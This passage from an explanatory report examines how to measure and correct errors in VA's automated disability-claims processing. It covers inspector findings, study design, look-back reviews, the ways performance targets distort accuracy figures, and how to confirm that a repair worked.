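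Denominators also help to test VA's explanation. Evidence errors grew fivefold between 2021 and 2026, but VA measures the growth in appeals from 2020. Higher-level reviews nearly doubled between 2020 and 2021, from 60,005 to 115,835, then grew by a factor of about 2.5 from 2021 to 2025. Multiplying this 2.5 by the rise in the share sent back (35/23, or about 1.5) gives 3.7. The rest of the fivefold increase must come from further growth in appeals in 2026, more errors per decision sent back, or a difference in how VA counts the two. More appeals therefore explain much of the increase, but not all of it.

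Changes in who appeals could explain some of the higher share. The PACT Act of 2022 also brought in many claims about toxic exposure, which may be harder to decide. Hennings suggests that reviewers have become more willing to overrule the original decision, which would raise the share sent back even if first decisions were no worse.

The last step is attribution. Two rough checks suggest that the tool isn't the only cause:

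- **Timing.** Evidence errors had already risen in fiscal year 2022. By the end of that year, the project had completed only 183 of the blood-pressure claims it began with.
- **Scale.** The tool handled about 50,000 decisions a month in April 2026. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* gives figures for completed claims that work out at about 250,000 a month, so the tool probably touched about a fifth of them. If a fifth of appealed decisions involved the tool, and reviewers still sent back 23% of the others, they would have to send back 83% of the tool's share to reach 35% overall.

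The tool could still be one cause among several. VA was also working much faster, and MeriTalk reports that average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) attributes the mistakes to the hurry. The official who presented the 94% figure to Congress credited AI-assisted tools with the improvement, but an overall accuracy rate can't show that the tools helped, just as the appeal data can't show that they did harm. The improvement may also be partly chance. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, cites VA figures of 91.6% for 2024 and 93.5% for 2025, but VA designs its sample to be accurate only to within five percentage points.

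### What the inspectors found in the files

The best direct evidence about the tool is several years old and covers only high blood pressure. VA OIG inspectors drew two random samples of 30 from the first 183 claims, all from veterans seeking a higher rating for that condition (*Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project*, 2023). They found that 16 of the 60 decisions were wrong, or 27%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 39%. They also found faults in 28 of the 60 summaries, including one that listed a blood-pressure reading from 1902, decades before the veteran was born.

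VA's own checks had missed this. An internal review rated the summaries 100% accurate, but a contractor later found errors in all 37 that it examined. VA's routine quality reviews had covered only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. Even if 27% of decisions were wrong, a random sample of three would contain no errors about 39% of the time. A national accuracy figure is almost useless for judging a new tool that handles few cases.

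The inspectors also showed why it is hard to separate human from automated error. They traced most of the wrong decisions to the project's instructions, which said that one blood-pressure reading could be enough, whereas the department's manual called for three in an examination. In another case, the software and the employee both contributed to the error. The software's summary left out a reading, and the employee, who was supposed to check the full file, apparently relied on the summary and set the rating too high.

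VA rejected a recommendation to link its checks of the summaries with its checks of final decisions, because it saw "no direct link (or causation)" between the technology and accuracy. That case shows that a faulty summary can lead to a wrong decision. But the inspectors had no similar claims processed without the tool, so their 27% doesn't show whether the tool made decisions worse. VA also reasonably objected that the inspectors had examined a very early version.

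People can also be wrong when they correct software. FedScoop's *VA OIG* reports that in six months of 2024, staff made nearly 10,000 unwarranted or poorly justified overrides of a different VA program, which calculates disability ratings.

### The study that would settle it

VA could start by splitting both published figures by whether the tool was involved. This would take little effort, but the two groups of claims differ in other ways. A presentation from SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, lists claims that don't go through the tool, including those about the nerve disease ALS. If the excluded claims are harder, the comparison will make the tool look better than it is.

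A better study would randomly assign suitable claims to staff who use the tool or to staff who gather the evidence by hand. Experts would review a random sample from each group without knowing which group a claim came from. They would work from the full medical record, with the summaries removed, and record wrong decisions, missing examinations and the harm each error caused.

Suppose 19% of claims contain an error without the tool, in line with the 2025 figure. The study would need about 1,060 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%, or about 285 in each group for a rise to 29%. VA could easily find that many, but a fair comparison faces other obstacles:

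- **Guidance.** Both groups need the same instructions. Otherwise the study might measure the effect of asking for one reading instead of three.
- **Missing evidence.** If the tool fails to order an examination, reviewers can see that one was needed but not what it would have found. VA would have to arrange some of these examinations afterwards.
- **Delay.** Veterans in the group without the tool might wait longer. In 2023 VA reported 25.1 days for a blood-pressure claim with the tool and 61.3 without, though it may have given the tool's claims priority.
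- **Changes to the tool.** An update halfway through would mix the results of two versions.
- **Time.** VA plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027, after which there will be few similar claims left to compare.

If VA won't assign claims at random, it could compare offices that start using the tool for a condition with offices that haven't started using it. The result would be weaker, because staffing and workload also differ between offices.

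### Responses in order of severity

An organisation can act before it has settled every question about causes. The hypothetical benefits agency could choose from these responses, listed from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When it is needed | What it doesn't fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the case | A reviewer confirms that a decision was wrong | Other cases with the same fault |
| Find others with the same fault | The cause could have affected other people | Cases the search can't recognise, and new errors |
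| Return a class of cases to people | The fault affects a group that staff can identify, such as applicants with a back payment | Errors outside the group |
| Restrict or stop the system | Errors are severe, widespread or of unknown cause | Decisions already made |
| Run a look-back review | The fault has affected decisions over months or years | Cases whose records no longer exist |

If the fault is serious, the agency should act immediately rather than try each response in turn. If the system is refusing people with no other income, the agency should stop automatic refusals the same day and investigate afterwards. It can often restrict the system without switching it off. For example, it could let approvals continue and have caseworkers decide all 4,000 refusals. Caseworkers who take over must not follow the faulty rule.

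### Finding the wrong refusals

The benefits agency found 16 errors in its sample of 200 refusals. The 95% interval for the error rate is 5% to 13%, which implies that between about 200 and 500 of the month's 4,000 refusals were wrong. The agency can correct the 16 immediately, but it doesn't know who most of the other people it wrongly refused are.

The reviewers should first sort the 16 errors by cause. Suppose the system had treated a one-off back payment as regular income in ten of them. Each sampled refusal represents 20, so this fault probably caused about 200 wrong refusals that month. The agency can search its records for refused applicants who had a back payment and whose income was otherwise under the limit.

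The next table assumes that 320 refusals were wrong, 190 of them because of back payments. After the search, the agency runs its AI reviewer on the other refusals. As before, the AI reviewer flags 80% of wrong decisions and 3% of correct ones, and each review takes half an hour.

| Step | Refusals to read | Hours | Wrong refusals found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search for back payments | 300 | 150 | 190 |
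| AI reviewer's flags among the other 3,700 | 211 | 106 | 104 |
| Both steps | 511 | 256 | 294 |

Reading all 4,000 refusals would take 2,000 hours and find at most 26 more errors, at 67 extra hours for each error. To reach the people affected, the agency could write to everyone whose refusal it hasn't re-read, explain the income figure it used and offer a review. It should also extend the deadline for appeals in the letter.

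#### When to re-decide all 4,000

The agency won't know that only 26 errors remain, so it should draw a fresh random sample of 200 from the 3,489 refusals that nobody has re-read since the search. If 26 of the 3,489 are wrong, the sample will contain one or two errors on average. If it contains eight, about 140 people are probably still wrongly refused, and the search has failed.

The agency should re-decide all the refusals if the errors have no cause it can search for, if the fresh sample shows that many errors remain, or if missing even a few would do grave harm. The case is also stronger when the error rate is very high, because reviewers then spend less time finding each wrong decision. They would need about 35 minutes per wrong decision at the 85% reversal rate of Michigan's automated fraud findings.

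Re-deciding every refusal may be justified even if only 8% were wrong. If reviewers cost $50 an hour, finding each wrong refusal would cost about $310, which could be less than one month of the benefit. If the agency can't spare the 13 or 14 reviewers this would take, it should start with applicants who have no other income. A second person should check each reversal, because reviewers who wrongly overturned 2% of the 3,680 correct refusals would create 74 wrong approvals.

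### Running a look-back review

A look-back review extends the search to earlier months. The agency uses its change log to find when the fault began, then runs past applications through the faulty and corrected versions to see where the answers differ. If the back-payment fault had lasted a year at the same rate, there would be about 3,600 files to read and 2,280 people to compensate. If the log doesn't show when the fault began, reviewers can sample earlier months until they reach a period without it.

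VA carried out a small review of this kind after it settled on three blood-pressure readings. Its national quality staff re-examined 35 automated cases that had relied on a single reading, and 27 needed correction.

People shouldn't have to apply for a correction, since most of those affected don't know about the fault. The agency should pay the missed benefits, cancel any penalties or debts that resulted, and tell people what happened.

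Correcting wrong approvals requires more caution. WHQR points out that VA may try to take the benefit away from survivors it mistakenly approved. They have a right to a hearing but only limited time to request one. The agency should decide before the review starts whether it will reclaim money from people who did nothing wrong. It might stop future payments after fair notice and let people keep past ones.

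The agency should also count completed corrections, because ordering one doesn't guarantee it happens. When VA's reviewers find an error on appeal, VA has to open a new claim to correct it. A report on how software delayed this step found that VA had not opened the new claim within 48 hours for 4,585 of 5,065 such reviews (91%) (VA OIG, 2024).

### How targets distort measurement

A target gives people a reason to improve the figure, which is sometimes easier than improving the decisions. Suppose 100 claims cover three conditions each and 20 of the 300 conditions are wrong, so accuracy by condition is 93.3%. If staff add one easy condition to every claim and get all of them right, accuracy rises to 95%, even though the same 20 conditions are still wrong.

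Targets for speed can mislead in a similar way. According to Hennings, VA measures the time for a higher-level review separately from the time for the correction that follows, each against a target of 125 days. If each stage takes 100 days, both meet the target, but the veteran has waited 200 days. Hennings notes that VA OIG has recommended reporting the combined time.

Pressure for output can also affect the decisions themselves. At a hearing described in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, Representative Nikki Budzinski said VA punishes employees who miss production standards while giving them unreliable tools. The veterans' organisation American Legion (2025) reported from VA's Chicago office that guidance had "shifted in pursuit of performance metrics over quality". It also reviewed 50 random cases there, and failures in the duty to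 gather evidence came first in its list of errors. For American Legion's *Regional Office Action Review* (2025) in San Juan, the office under review selected the 50 cases. It may have selected them fairly, but an office with a target to meet shouldn't choose its own sample.

An organisation can also reduce its error count by changing the rules. VA's manual used to require a long explanation in decisions on survivors' benefits, and nearly all the automated ones lacked it. VA removed the requirement in March 2025, the same month the inspectors shared this finding. The inspectors agreed that short explanations are often enough, so the change may have been sensible. But a later fall in this kind of error would not mean the system had improved. When the definition of an error changes, the agency should score the same sample under the old and new rules and publish both results.

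The benefits agency can limit these effects by publishing the number of wrong refusals alongside the percentage and by keeping its reviewers' pay and promotion independent of the results. Someone outside the agency should be able to recalculate the figures. GAO could not verify the accuracy rate of VA's appeals board for two of four years, partly because the board had lost data.

### Confirming that a repair worked

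The agency should first run the known wrong cases through the repaired system. They should all come out right, but this proves little if the developers used the same cases to write the repair. The agency should also rerun a random sample of cases the system previously got right, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

The third test uses new decisions. If reviewers read 60 new refusals of applicants with back payments and find no errors, the 3/n rule supports an error rate below 5% in that group, compared with 63% (190 of 300) before the repair.

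The overall error rate should fall too. Without the back-payment errors, about 130 of 3,810 refusals would be wrong, or 3.4%. The agency could decide beforehand to count the repair as confirmed if a sample of 200 refusals contains nine errors or fewer. The sample would pass about 85% of the time if the repair worked, and less than 4% of the time if the error rate were still 8%.

Reviewers should compare errors after a repair with the baseline rather than with the month that prompted the repair. Suppose that month's sample contained 23 errors by chance, although the true rate was still 8%. The next sample would contain 16 on average, so a useless repair would seem to have removed almost a third of the errors.

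VA's blood-pressure summaries show why an independent check is needed. Project leaders told the inspectors that they had changed the search software and encouraged them to look at later claims. The share of faulty summaries was 37% in the first sample and 57% in the second. Each sample had only 30 claims, so the increase doesn't prove that the summaries got worse, but it makes an improvement of more than about five percentage points unlikely.

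When the fault is in a fixed rule, a few cases can be enough to show that it has not been repaired. VA OIG read 20 decisions from the survivors' benefits system, made in September and October 2025, and found errors similar to those it had reported to VA that March. VA said it would carry out the inspectors' recommendations later in 2026 (Nieberg, 2026, *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*). VA is also moving these claims to a new platform, which will need its own tests because the old rules may carry over.
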